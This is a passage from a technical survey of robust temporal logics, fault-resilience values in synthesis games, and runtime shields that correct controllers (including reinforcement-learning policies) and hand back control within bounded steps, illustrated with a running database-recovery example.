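The scores of T3 and T4 do not show whether an unrepaired failure could have been repaired. Ordinary CTL can express this difference with EFφ, so a branching-time version of rLTL should be able to do so too. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2022) defines such a version, called rCTL. It assigns the same five values to paths. The quantifier A takes the lowest value among all paths from a state, and E takes the highest.

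| Formula | N | C | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGφ | 0001 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| EGφ | 1111 | 0111 | 0111 | 0000 |
| AG EFφ | 0001 | 0001 | 0001 | 0000 |

EGφ separates the recoverable states from L. From C and B, the best path repairs the service and then keeps it running, while every path from L has the value 0000. rCTL therefore does help, but the benefit comes from the path quantifier it shares with CTL, not from its five values.

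The extra values add little for the reset property AG EFφ. Once a run reaches a state with no path to φ, no later state has one either. The values 0111 and 0011, which require a run to lose such a path and later regain it, therefore never occur for this formula.

They can occur when the return path has a length limit, as in an example by Nayak and colleagues. An office robot should always be able to return to its dock in one step, assuming that people never visit the dock. The robot can lose this ability by moving away and regain it by moving closer. If people visit the dock a few times and then stop, the robust specification requires that, from some point on, the robot always be able to return in one step. If people keep visiting but also keep leaving, it requires this only infinitely often.

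The values also let rCTL express that every path satisfies the stability template FGφ, which CTL cannot express. This property holds if AGφ has a value of at least 0111.

### What a monitor can conclude

All these values describe infinite traces, but a monitor has access only to the run so far. The usual LTL monitor reports "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

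Such a monitor can refute the deadline template once a deadline passes without recovery, but it can never refute the progress template, G(¬φ → Fφ). It can't confirm either template, because a later violation might last too long or never end.

A monitor needs a model of the system to declare a failure irreversible. Given a model of the database's transitions, it can report at position 2 of T4 that the run violates GFφ, but it never reaches a verdict on T3. If the model omits a backup, the monitor may report a failure as irreversible when somebody can still repair it.

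Mascle and colleagues extend the usual model-free monitor to rLTL. Their monitor gives each of the four digits a separate verdict of 0, 1 or "?" (undecided). For Gφ, it has four possible outputs.

| Run so far | Output |
|---|---|
| empty | ???? |
| φ has always held | ???1 |
| φ has never held | 0??? |
| φ has both held and failed | 0??1 |

An example is a drone that should fly stably throughout its mission but takes off in bad weather. An LTL monitor reports a violation at the first unstable moment, and that verdict never changes. The rLTL monitor outputs 0??? during take-off and 0??1 once the drone is stable, so an operator can see the improvement.

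This improvement is limited. For the database, the output is ???1 at position 0 of every test trace and 0??1 from position 1 onward, whether somebody repairs the service, leaves it broken or loses the backup. The drone's output improved only because the drone began in violation, and it would not change if the drone became unstable again. The second and third digits represent lasting recovery and repeated recovery respectively, but no finite run determines either of them for Gφ.

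Mascle and colleagues prove more generally that no finite run can produce the complete verdict 0011 or 0001 for any formula. For some formulas, the monitor can refine its output up to four times, whereas an LTL monitor can change its output only once, from "undecided" to a definite verdict.

They build the monitor in three steps:

1. For each of the five values, construct a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts exactly those on which the formula has that value.
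2. In each automaton, find the states from which it can still accept some continuation. The automaton can then read a finite run and determine whether its value is still possible.
3. Make the five machines deterministic, so that each has exactly one next state for every input, and run them side by side. A digit is 0 or 1 if all the values that are still possible agree on it, and "?" otherwise.

After N C, for example, Gφ can still have the value 0111, 0011 or 0001. All three begin with 0 and end with 1 but differ in between, so the output is 0??1. The finished monitor can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, the same bound as for LTL monitors.

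Mascle and colleagues tested the approach on a set of formulas from an earlier study of LTL monitoring by Bauer and others. A formula is monitorable if, however a run begins, some finite continuation would produce a verdict. All of the formulas were monitorable in rLTL, while 44% were not monitorable in LTL.

This result is limited because one settled digit counts as a verdict. GFφ is not monitorable in LTL, but it is in rLTL, because the output becomes ???1 the first time φ holds. For the database, which starts in N, this happens at position 0, and the output then stays the same for the rest of the run. rLTL is also worse for some formulas. The negation of GFφ is not monitorable in rLTL, since its output is always ????, and one formula that is always true in LTL, and so trivially monitorable there, is not monitorable in rLTL.

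### The cost of checking and synthesis

Software usually checks a system against an LTL formula by translating the formula into an automaton. If the formula has n distinct subformulas, the automaton has on the order of 2ⁿ states, because each subformula can be true or false. Tabuada and Neider adapt the translation to rLTL, where each subformula has five possible values, and get on the order of 5ⁿ states. For n = 10, that is about 9.8 million instead of 1,024, ignoring a smaller factor in both bounds.

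Anevlavis and colleagues reduce the bound to 3ⁿ, or 59,049 for n = 10, for a large part of rLTL that restricts the left side of nested implications. Only subformulas with "always" or the related operator "release" contribute a factor of 3, and the others contribute a factor of 2. If three of the ten subformulas use these operators, the bound is 2⁷ × 3³ = 3,456, a little more than three times the LTL figure. In every case, the checking time grows linearly with the size of the system.

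In the coarser terms of complexity theory, the robust logics cost nothing extra. Every problem in this table is complete for its class.

| Logic | Checking a system | Synthesizing a system |
|---|---|---|
| CTL and rCTL | polynomial time | exponential time |
| LTL and rLTL | polynomial space (PSPACE) | doubly exponential time |
| CTL\* and rCTL\* | polynomial space (PSPACE) | doubly exponential time |

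Nayak and colleagues therefore say that robustness comes "for free" in branching-time logics. However, the complexity classes do not distinguish 2ⁿ from 5ⁿ, a difference that a user would notice.

Synthesis with five values has a further problem, because the designer asks for a controller that guarantees at least a certain value against the worst possible environment. Suppose the environment can cause at most two faults in the database and always acts before the agent can make a repair. It can delete the data and then the backup, so the best value of Gφ that any agent can guarantee is 0001. Every run that starts in N has at least this value, so if the environment instead uses its first fault on a misconfiguration, an agent that never corrects the setting still meets its target.

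*Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) addresses this with adaptive strategies, in which the agent monitors the environment's moves and aims for the best value it can still guarantee. After the misconfiguration, only one fault is left. The agent can correct the setting and, if a deletion follows, restore the backup. It can now guarantee 0111, so an adaptive strategy requires it to correct the setting. Computing an adaptive strategy takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary LTL synthesis does. A stronger kind of strategy, which also gives the environment as many chances as possible to make a harmless move, does not always exist.

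## Controllers ranked by the number of faults they survive

In the last example, the designer had to state in advance that the environment could cause at most two faults. Another approach leaves the number open and computes, for each state, how many faults the best possible controller can survive from there.

### A game with moves that neither player chooses

Synthesis tools usually treat controller design as a game between the controller and its environment. The players move a token around a graph whose nodes are the system's states. Each state belongs to one player, who chooses the next transition. The game goes on forever, and the controller wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification.

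Faults are difficult to represent in this game. If the environment can cause them at any time, it can often defeat every controller. Leaving them out of the graph produces a controller that makes no provision for them. A realistic model of when faults occur is hard to write and makes the game much larger.

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada proposed a way around this in 2016. They add disturbance edges, which are extra transitions from the controller's states. Whenever the controller moves, a disturbance may override the move and send the token along one of these edges. Neither player decides when this happens, and the model includes no assumption about how often it does.

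They solved these games for safety specifications, which tools also use to build shields. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, extended the method to a much wider class of specifications, including recovery goals such as GFφ. They call a strategy α-resilient from a state if it wins every run from there that contains fewer than α disturbances. The state's resilience value is the largest α for which the controller has such a strategy.

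| Resilience value | From this state, the controller can guarantee a win |
|---|---|
| 0 | not even without disturbances |
| k (1, 2, 3, …) | with up to k − 1 disturbances, but not with k |
| ω | with any finite number of disturbances, but not with infinitely many |
| ω+1 | even with infinitely many disturbances |

The symbol ω denotes the first infinite number, so "fewer than ω" means finitely many faults and "fewer than ω+1" also allows infinitely many. The word "fewer" is awkward for finite values, because a state with value 2 survives only one fault.

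The two infinite values correspond to two of the recovery templates. Suppose the only possible fault in the database is a misconfiguration, N → C, and the agent always corrects it at the next step. N has the value ω+1 for the goal GFφ, because φ keeps returning even if the faults never stop. For FGφ, its value is only ω, because infinitely many faults prevent φ from holding permanently.

### Values for the database

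Now let the disturbances be N → C, N → B and B → L, as in the discussion of self-stabilization. The agent selects all other transitions, and its goal is GFφ.

The algorithm starts with the states from which the controller loses even without disturbances. Here that is only L, which gets 0. It then alternates between two updates until nothing changes:

- The disturbance update looks for states with a disturbance edge to a state of known value k, and gives them k + 1.
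- The risk update gives a state the value k if the controller can't both achieve its goal and avoid all states with values up to k.

The edge B → L gives B the value 1. The risk update adds nothing yet, because an agent in N can stay there and an agent in C can move to N. In the next round, the edge N → B gives N the value 2. The risk update then applies to C. No fault in this model can affect an agent that stays in C, but φ never holds there. To achieve GFφ, the agent must go to N and risk a fault, so C also gets 2.

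The following table shows these values along the four test traces.

| Trace | Values at positions 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| T1 = N C N N N N … | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| T2 = N B B B N N … | 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| T3 = N C C C C C … | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| T4 = N B L L L L … | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

An ordinary game determines only whether the agent wins from each state. Without disturbance edges, the agent wins from N, C and B and loses from L. If the environment controls the disturbances, the agent loses from every state. B and N have the same result in both games, but their resilience values differ because these count the faults needed to reach irreversible failure. On T4, EFφ becomes false only when the backup is gone, whereas the resilience value drops at position 1, while somebody can still restore it.

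The values don't show whether the service is working, so T1 and T3 look the same. They also don't depend on how quickly the agent recovers. An agent that waits a million steps in B before restoring the backup is as resilient, by this definition, as one that restores it immediately, even though the second fault could occur at any step of the wait. Neider and colleagues acknowledge that optimally resilient strategies can differ in how often they expose the system to disturbances, and leave this problem to future work.

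### What the computation costs

After the two updates stop changing anything, the remaining states have the value ω or ω+1. To tell them apart, the algorithm solves one more game, in which the environment may use disturbance edges at any time. The states from which the controller still wins have the value ω+1.

The whole computation solves a number of ordinary games proportional to the number of states. Neider and colleagues conclude that finding an optimally resilient controller adds only a polynomial overhead to finding an ordinary winning one.

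The result is most precise for parity games, which label each state with a whole number. The controller wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. GFφ becomes a parity condition if states where φ holds are labelled 2 and all others 1. The algorithm solves parity games with disturbances in quasipolynomial time, such as n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. This matches the best known bound for parity games without disturbances. The resulting controller needs no memory, since its move depends only on the current state. In B, such a controller has to restore the backup at once, because if it waited once, it would wait forever.

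The algorithm requires a goal that no finite beginning of a run can decide. GFφ and FGφ qualify, but the deadline template doesn't, because a single missed deadline violates it. For deadline goals, the designer first adds memory to the states, such as a counter of the steps since φ failed. In *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann extend the resilience values to safety games on systems with a stack, which can have infinitely many states.

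### Faults that strike close together

If N is 2, an agent is guaranteed to survive only one fault in the whole run. But an agent that restores the backup immediately can survive a deletion every year forever. It fails only if a second fault destroys the backup before the agent restores it.

In *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012) count only dense failures, those that strike before the system has recovered from earlier ones. They call a system k-resilient if it can recover from groups of up to k faults infinitely many times, provided that it has enough fault-free time after each group.

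Recovery here means regaining the ability to survive as many faults as before. Suppose three copies of a program vote on every result. If one copy fails, the other two still outvote it. But without a repair, a second failure leaves one correct copy against two faulty ones, so the system survives one fault but is not 1-resilient.

To find the k-resilient states, the algorithm starts with every state except the error states, from which there is no recovery. It then removes each state from which the controller can't both stay in the remaining set until a fault occurs and return to that set after a group of up to k faults. Removing a state can make other states fail this test, so the algorithm repeats the test until there are no more states to remove. From any state that is left, the controller can recover from up to k faults, and each time it returns to the set, it can recover from up to k more.

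In one example, a plane flies for 20 hours, a component fails every 10 hours on average, and a repair takes 36 seconds. After any failure, the chance that another follows within the repair time is about 1 in 1,000. The mean time between pairs of dense failures is therefore 10,000 hours, compared with 10 hours between single failures.

| k | Chance of more than k failures during the flight | Chance of more than k dense failures |
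|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 32.3% | 0.0002% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0000002% |

(For k = 2, the paper prints 33.3%, but the Poisson distribution it uses gives 32.3%.) These figures assume that failures are independent. If a power surge can damage several components at once, dense failures are much more common than the last column suggests.

In the database, with L as the error state, N is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient, and B is only 0-resilient. C is k-resilient for every k because the definition requires the controller to avoid error states, not to restore φ, and the model has no faults from C. An agent can therefore leave the service misconfigured forever. If the designer adds a fault from C to B, because a careless command can also delete a misconfigured database, C becomes only as resilient as N.

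For a given k, the computation takes time at most proportional to the product of the number of states, the size of the graph and k. Huang and colleagues tested it on a model of an aircraft computer in which processors can either run the main program or repair damaged memory. It took 3.54 seconds with six processors and six memory modules, and 135 seconds with eight of each.

Their method handles only specifications that forbid certain states, and the designer must rerun it for each k they want to try. Neider and colleagues point out that the 2016 follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for the Maximum Software Resilience against Dense Errors*, has the same limits, whereas their own algorithm finds the best value for every state in a single run.

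### Broken assumptions as faults

Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu gave k-resilience a related meaning in 2014. In their definition, a fault is any moment at which the environment breaks one of the specification's assumptions. The system must keep working correctly through up to k faults, and through up to k more once it has had enough time to recover.

Huang and colleagues need a graph that already includes every possible fault. Ehlers and Topcu need only the assumptions, because they treat any violation of an assumption as a fault. In RATSY's two-client arbiter, the fault would be two simultaneous requests. Ehlers and Topcu's condition is stricter than RATSY's, which allows any finite number of errors after such a fault.

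A specification often contains several assumptions, and a system may have to tolerate fewer violations of one to tolerate more of another. Ehlers and Topcu's method therefore gives the designer all the Pareto-optimal systems, those that can't be made to tolerate more violations of one assumption without tolerating fewer of another. It rewrites the specification so that an existing synthesis tool can construct these systems.

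### A robot that takes the wider passage

*Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) applies resilience values to robots. Its motivating example is a robot that serves coffee in an office and sometimes drives through spilled water. No controller can guarantee the task if the designer assumes the whole floor is always wet, but if the designer ignores the water, the robot may drive so close to a door frame that one slip causes a collision.

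Their tool, RESCOT, divides the robot's surroundings into a grid, which turns the continuous system into a finite graph. It computes the transitions twice, once for ordinary disturbances and once for occasional large ones, called spikes. Any transition that appears only in the second computation becomes a disturbance edge, so users don't have to add these edges by hand. An obstacle works like L in the database, because a robot that hits one stays there forever.

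In one simulation, the robot can reach its target through a narrow or a wide passage. Both are safe under ordinary disturbances, so the standard tool, SCOTS, selects the shorter route through the narrow passage, while RESCOT selects the wide one. The states have 16 different resilience values when the spikes are small but only 3 when the spikes are four times as large, because it takes fewer large spikes to push the robot into an obstacle. SCOTS took 1,453 seconds to build its controller, while RESCOT took 26,484 seconds for the small spikes and 2,948 for the large ones.

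In another simulation, the robot can satisfy either of two recovery templates. It can reach the left target and eventually stay there forever, or visit the right target infinitely often. When both targets are large, the robot goes to the nearer one. When the left target is small, repeated spikes could push the robot out of it infinitely often, which would violate the first template. The robot then goes to the right target from every starting point, because it can still satisfy the second template under infinitely many spikes.

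### Changing the assumptions after a fault

All these methods need a list of possible faults, or at least of assumptions that might fail, before the system starts. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) instead lets the robot revise its specification after something unexpected happens.

A monitor checks the assumptions at every step. If the environment breaks one, the robot stops what it is doing and weakens the assumption just enough to allow what it has observed. If its existing skills can no longer guarantee the task, the program searches for new ones. If the search fails, the program ends and reports the problem to the user.

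In the demonstration, a robot carried a cup between two tables and had to move a block out of the way first. The robot had assumed that a stone would stay still, but somebody moved it to where the block should go. The software took 0.4 seconds to weaken the assumption, 16 seconds to find a new skill (putting the block where the stone had been) and 1.1 seconds to build a new controller. Later, the cup became empty while the robot was carrying it, and the search for new movements took 10.7 seconds.

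This approach does not guarantee in advance how many faults the robot can survive. It also depends on the situation not getting worse during the search. A robot can usually stand still for 17 seconds, but a database agent in state B might lose its backup in that time.

### Likelihood and repair time

The main objection to counting faults is that the count does not reflect how likely each fault is. Suppose one design fails only after two faults, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and another fails after a single fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the faults are independent, the first design fails with a probability of 1 in 100, yet it gets the higher resilience value.

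Huang and colleagues reply that the count deliberately simplifies the real aim, which is to make errors unlikely. They argue that optimizing against a full probabilistic model takes too much computation and produces complicated controllers, and that the exact probabilities are usually unknown. Samuel and colleagues add that a designer may also want to know whether a controller that succeeds 99% of the time is certain to succeed when no spike occurs, which the probability alone doesn't show. A resilience value of at least 1 guarantees success in that case.

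The objection also concerns repair time. Dense failures partly address this, because faults count together only if the system has not recovered between them. Huang and colleagues also describe a version in which the controller can start a repair but doesn't control when it finishes. That version sets no time limit on repairs and assumes only that they eventually finish. The 36 seconds in the plane example are used in the probability estimate, not in the game.

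These replies are convincing when nobody knows the probabilities, but much less so when one fault is clearly a thousand times more likely than another. A designer can then leave the rare fault out of the model, but the values are very sensitive to that decision. In the PocketOS incident, a single call deleted the database and the backups the customer knew about. If the designer adds such an event to the example as a disturbance edge from N to L, the values of N and C fall from 2 to 1, the same value as B, however rare the event is.

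## Shields that must hand back control within k steps

The synthesis methods in the previous section build a new controller. Often a controller already exists, but it is too complex to verify, or another company supplied it without source code. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) leave such a controller, which they call the design, unchanged. They attach a small program, the shield, which reads the design's inputs and outputs. If an output would break a safety rule, the shield replaces it in the same step.

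A shield must satisfy two requirements, correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the design and the shield together obey the rule, whatever the design does. Minimum interference means that the shield passes on the design's outputs unchanged unless it has to correct an error, and then deviates from them as little as possible. Without this second requirement, a shield for traffic lights could ignore the design and show red in every direction forever. Some earlier enforcement methods stop the program or delay its actions until they are known to be safe, but a shield can do neither because the hardware needs an output at every step.

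"Recovery" here means that the design regains control over the output. The combined system never breaks the rule, so it has no violation to recover from. After an error, a k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the error. It must then pass on the design's outputs unchanged until the next error.

### One step of interference at a crossing

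The main example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. Its output is two letters, with the highway first, so gr means green for the highway and red for the farm road. The shield enforces three rules:

- The output is never gg.
- The output is rr whenever an emergency vehicle approaches.
- The lights never switch between gr and rg without passing through rr.

Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs in a published controller to test the shield. One bug makes the controller switch directly from rg to gr if the last car leaves the farm road at a rare moment. In their test run, this happens at step 7.

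| Step | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | rg | gr | gr | gr |
| 1-stabilizing shield | rg | rr | gr | gr |
| Another possible correction | rg | rg | rr | gr |

Both corrections satisfy the rules. But if the shield shows rg at step 7, the design's gr at step 8 is another direct switch, and the shield must deviate again. Only a shield with k = 2 or more could make that correction. The other bug leaves the farm road green when an emergency vehicle approaches, and the shield corrects it by showing rr.

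The number k counts only the steps at which the two outputs differ, and a short deviation can have longer consequences. In another test, the design is an arbiter that controls access to a shared bus on an ARM chip. Once a burst of four transfers begins, no other access may begin until it ends. A planted bug makes the arbiter start its next burst one step too early, at step 7, and the shield suppresses the start. The shield deviates only at that step, but the arbiter then behaves as if the burst were under way and starts nothing else until the burst would have ended. Its internal state doesn't match the state of the bus again until step 11, and the suppressed burst never takes place.

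### The last point at which a correction is certain to work

A shield can change the design's outputs but not its inputs, so it sometimes has to act before anything has gone wrong. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two safe states, r₀ and r₁, and an unsafe one. In r₀, the system moves to r₁ if the output differs from the input. In r₁, the next input alone determines whether the system enters the unsafe state. Reaching r₁ breaks no rule, but a shield that waits until then can no longer guarantee safety.

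The shield therefore acts when the design is about to leave the winning region, the set of states from which some choice of outputs can obey the rule forever, whatever the inputs. In the example, this region contains only r₀. An output counts as an error if it leads out of the region, even if the next state is safe.

In the database example, the design is the agent, its outputs are the agent's commands, and the rule is G¬L, which means that the system never enters L. Suppose only the agent can misconfigure the service or delete the data, but the environment determines when the backup expires. Whether B belongs to the winning region then depends on the backup.

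If the backup can expire at once, even during a restore, no command in B is certain to prevent L, so B is outside the region and the shield must block the deletion in N. If a restore always finishes before the backup expires, B is inside the region. The shield must then allow the deletion, because under minimum interference it may not change a command after which the rule can still be kept. In B, it intervenes if the agent does anything other than restore the backup, because the backup may expire even while the agent waits.

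| Agent's run without a shield | With a shield, if the backup can expire at once | With a shield, if a restore always finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| T1 = N C N N … | unchanged | unchanged |
| T2 = N B B B N N … | N N … | N B N … |
| T3 = N C C C … | unchanged | unchanged |
| T4 = N B L L … | N N … | N B N … |

Both shields prevent irreversible failure, but neither repairs the misconfiguration in T3, because G¬L does not require the service to work. The right-hand shield interferes less but allows one step without data.

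Minimum interference also means that the shield must allow any action that is safe according to its world model, even if the model is wrong. If the model represented the call that deleted PocketOS's database and backups as a move to B, from which a restore always succeeds, the shield would have to allow the call.

### Building the shield

After an error, the shield must keep checking a design whose internal state it can't read. Suppose the lights show rg and the design outputs gg. A correct design could have output rg or rr, so the shield tracks both possibilities, an approach Bloem and colleagues call "innocent until proved guilty". If the next output is gr, the shield drops rg, because only rr can come before gr. If the next output is rg while an emergency vehicle approaches, neither possibility allows it, and the shield counts a second error.

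The construction combines this tracking with a limit on deviation:

1. A violation monitor computes the winning region and tracks the set of states the design could be in. It also has a counter, which an error sets to k and which then falls by one at each step.
2. A deviation monitor records whether the shield's last output differed from the design's.
3. Software combines both monitors with the rule into a safety game. The opponent chooses the inputs and the design's outputs, and the shield chooses its own outputs. The shield loses if its output breaks the rule or if it deviates outside the steps that the counter allows.
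4. The software solves the game for k = 1. If the shield can't win, the software tries k = 2, then k = 3, and so on.

The shield is a winning strategy for the game. It works for every design with the same inputs and outputs because the opponent may choose any outputs for the design. If engineers have proved that the design obeys certain rules, an additional monitor can use this to make the shield smaller, but none of the 2015 experiments needed it.

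### A second error during recovery

In the 2015 construction, if a second error occurs before the k steps are over, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rule but has no limit on how much it deviates. For the traffic lights, it could show red on both roads from then on.

The fail-safe state is absorbing, so the violation monitor never leaves it. The crossing stays safe, but the design permanently loses its guarantee of regaining control. Bloem and colleagues accept this because they assume errors are rare.

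A 1-stabilizing shield never enters fail-safe mode, because its recovery ends in the same step as the error. Even with k = 1, though, the shield must correct every step if the design makes an error at every step, so k limits the interference per error but not the total interference.

The alternative is to restart the counter after every error. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard definition, so its k-stabilizing shields can recover after any number of errors. The paper keeps the fail-safe mode as an option for systems in which errors are rare, since it often makes synthesis faster and the shield much smaller. A k-stabilizing shield is also more likely to exist with this option, because it has to guarantee less.

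### When no k is enough

For some rules, one error can force the shield to deviate forever. Bloem and colleagues give an abstract example with two outputs, which could control two valves. The design must either keep valve 1 open and valve 2 shut forever, or keep valve 1 shut forever. Suppose it begins by opening both. The shield must correct this to one of the two permitted patterns, and the design can then follow the other. The design makes no second error, because its later outputs fit a pattern it could have followed from the start. The shield can never switch to that pattern without breaking the rule, so no finite k is large enough to guarantee that it hands back control.

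Trying k = 1, 2, 3, ... never reveals this, because a failure at one value doesn't rule out the next. The solution is to drop k and require only that recovery be complete infinitely often, the same kind of goal as GFφ. In principle, a shield could meet this goal with recoveries that take 2 steps, then 4, then 8. But if the shield can win the game at all, it can win with a strategy that needs no memory beyond the current state of the game. In a finite game, such a strategy bounds the length of every recovery. Könighofer and colleagues use this method to find the smallest possible k or show that none exists.

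*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a more realistic setting. A drone flies between waypoints and must leave a restricted zone within two steps. When the planning software orders it to stay in the zone, the shield sends it to a neighbouring waypoint instead. The software still issues its next orders as if the drone were in the zone, so the next waypoint may be two steps from the drone's real position. If the operator keeps changing the destination, the drone may never catch up with the plan.

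When recovery within some number of steps can be guaranteed, an admissible shield guarantees it in the fewest possible steps. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the design cooperates. For example, the drone can catch up if the operator lets it stay at one waypoint for a while. On a map with 15 waypoints, recovery with a cooperating design took at least 5 to 7 steps, depending on the rules, and building the shields took 12 to 690 seconds.

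The weaker guarantee resembles EFφ, since it requires only that some continuation return control to the design. Assuming that such a continuation will occur is reasonable when an operator wants the mission to succeed, but not when somebody has tampered with the design. In that case, the shield would still enforce the safety rules but might never return control.

### The cost of building a shield

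The time needed to build a k-stabilizing shield by the 2015 method is at most proportional to

k² · 2^(2|R|) · |V|⁴ · |R|²,

where |R| is the number of states in the automaton for the rules to be enforced, and |V| is the same number for the rules already proved. The exponential term comes from the tracking, because after an error the design could be in any subset of the |R| states. For k = 1 and no proved rules, the game has at most 528 states if |R| = 4, as with the traffic lights, but about 168 million if |R| = 20. The size of the design does not appear in the formula, so a shield for a few simple rules can be practical even when nobody could verify the design itself.

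The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second to build and needs only 5 one-bit memory cells and 41 logic gates. Shields for the bus arbiter were harder to build. For a set of three rules with 12 states in total, synthesis took 0.1 seconds and found a solution with k = 1. A set with 18 states needed k = 2 and took 242 seconds. Synthesis did not finish within an hour for three other sets, which had 12, 17 and 23 states. The number of outputs also matters, since the 12-state set that did not finish had seven outputs and the one that did had three.

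Bloem and colleagues also built shields for the first ten formulas in a well-known list of common LTL specifications. Some of these are liveness properties, such as Fp, which a shield can't enforce directly. Könighofer and colleagues explain that minimum interference requires a shield to wait until a violation would otherwise become unavoidable, which never happens with a liveness property. Bloem and colleagues therefore added deadlines. With a deadline of 256 steps, the shield for Fp took 33 seconds to build. For a more complicated formula, raising the deadline from 12 steps to 16 increased the build time from 5.4 seconds to 377 and the shield's size from 2,901 gates to 13,140.

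A shield can therefore enforce the deadline template but not the progress template, and it intervenes as late as the deadline allows. With k = 3, a shield for the database would not interfere with the agent in T3 while the service was misconfigured at positions 1, 2 and 3. It would then correct the setting so that φ held at position 4. This minimizes interference but results in the longest outage that the specification allows.

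Another practical limit is that current shields enforce a single objective, which the designer fixes in advance, while safety requirements often change over time (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025).

### Writing the limit on deviation as a formula

The limit of k consecutive steps is only one way to restrict a shield. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2020) lets the designer write the restriction as a separate formula. The formula refers to "ok", which is true when the design obeys the rule, and "dev", which is true when the shield's output differs from the design's.

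| Shield | Limit on deviation |
|---|---|
| Burst shield | none |
| k-shield | dev holds for at most k steps in a row |
| k-stabilizing shield | ok and dev hold together for at most k steps in a row |
| e,d-shield | any part of the run with at most e errors has at most d deviations |

(For the last two, the shield also may not begin to deviate unless the design makes an error.)

A k-shield must satisfy G(dev → F≤k ¬dev), which is the deadline template with ¬dev in place of φ. Such a shield often doesn't exist, because a design that makes errors for more than k steps in a row can force the shield to deviate at every one of those steps. The k-stabilizing limit avoids this problem by counting only the steps at which the design is correct again. It therefore starts counting one step later than the 2015 definition, which includes the step of the error.

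The e,d-shield treats a burst of errors as one episode. For example, with e = 3 and d = 5, three errors in quick succession may cause at most five deviations in total.

Pandya and Wakankar's tool can build all these shields. It can also choose outputs that minimize the expected deviation over a fixed number of future steps, assuming that all inputs are equally likely. This matters most for the burst shield, because nothing else makes it return control quickly.

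The tool produced much smaller shields than earlier tools did. For one set of bus rules, it built a burst shield with 316 states in 37 seconds, while an earlier tool took 1,081 seconds to build a k-stabilizing shield with 4,648 states. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiments ran on unknown hardware and the burst shield does not guarantee recovery within k steps.

### Shields for rules about time

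*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) extends shields to timed automata, the models with clocks from the late-train example. One of its rules requires a light, once switched on, to stay on for between 1 and 5 time units. A design can break this rule by doing nothing. After exactly 5 units, the shield can't detect whether the design is about to switch the light off, so the shield may switch it off itself. At the last chance to prevent an error, a timed shield may therefore deviate from the design even though the design has not yet made one.

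Timed shields can offer two recovery guarantees. Guaranteed recovery means the shield stops deviating after some finite time, and time-bounded recovery means it stops within T time units. They differ in the same way as the progress and deadline templates.

Both guarantees assume that the design makes only one error in the whole run and that this error matches one of a list of fault models. Each fault model consists of two copies of the specification, one for behaviour before the error and one for behaviour after it, joined by a single faulty transition. In the light-switch example, the faulty transition could be an unexpected "off" signal that also resets the clock. Other fault models cover a missed reset, clocks that swap their values, or a jump to the wrong location.

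After an error, the shield compares the design's outputs with every fault model and discards the models that could not have produced those outputs. It returns control once the location and clock readings in every remaining model match its own record. It can do this without identifying the error, because the remaining models all put the design in the same state.

If the design never resets one of its clocks, an error that changes the clock's reading leaves a permanent difference, and no shield can guarantee recovery. Covering every possible error of a certain type can also require exponentially many fault models, which may make the shield impractical to build.

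The experiments tested timed shields on platoons of 2 to 10 simulated cars, in which a controller trained by trial and error had to follow a leading car closely without hitting it. In 1,000 simulations for each number of cars, the controllers crashed between 0 and 983 times without a shield and never crashed with one. (The paper also gives the number of simulations as 10,000, but the average times before a crash fit only 1,000.) The tested shields had no recovery guarantee, so the results do not show how quickly a timed shield can return control.

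## Reinforcement-learning shields that check a backup policy

The shields in the previous section depend on software that computes in advance every state from which the rule can still hold. For a physical machine, this requires a model of how the machine moves, which is often unavailable. A less demanding method relies on one trusted controller, the backup policy. An untrusted controller may act as long as the backup policy could still take over afterwards and bring the system to safety.

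The untrusted controller usually comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This policy is often a neural network that nobody can verify. The backup policy can be much simpler, and a safety proof has to cover only the backup and the rule for switching to it.

### When the backup policy can still take over

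Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use this method for systems whose dynamics are initially unknown. The designer specifies a safe set of states that the system may enter. For a cart that balances a pole, these are the states in which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is on its track.

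The designer also supplies the backup policy and an invariant set, a part of the safe set that the system never leaves while the backup policy acts. The backup policy is a linear controller:

u = u₀ − K(x − x₀).

Here x is the current state, x₀ is a point where the system can rest, u₀ is the action that keeps it there, and K is a fixed matrix. The further the system is from x₀, the harder the controller pushes it back.

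The shield lets the system leave the invariant set because the safe set is often much larger, so staying inside the invariant set would be safe but needlessly strict. A state is recoverable if, when the learned policy makes one move and the backup policy then acts for N steps, the system stays in the safe set throughout and reaches the invariant set at some point. Disturbances and sensor noise are random, so the shield requires only that this happen with probability at least 1 − ε. If the state passes, the learned policy moves. Otherwise, the backup policy does, and unlike a k-stabilizing shield, it may keep control for any number of steps.

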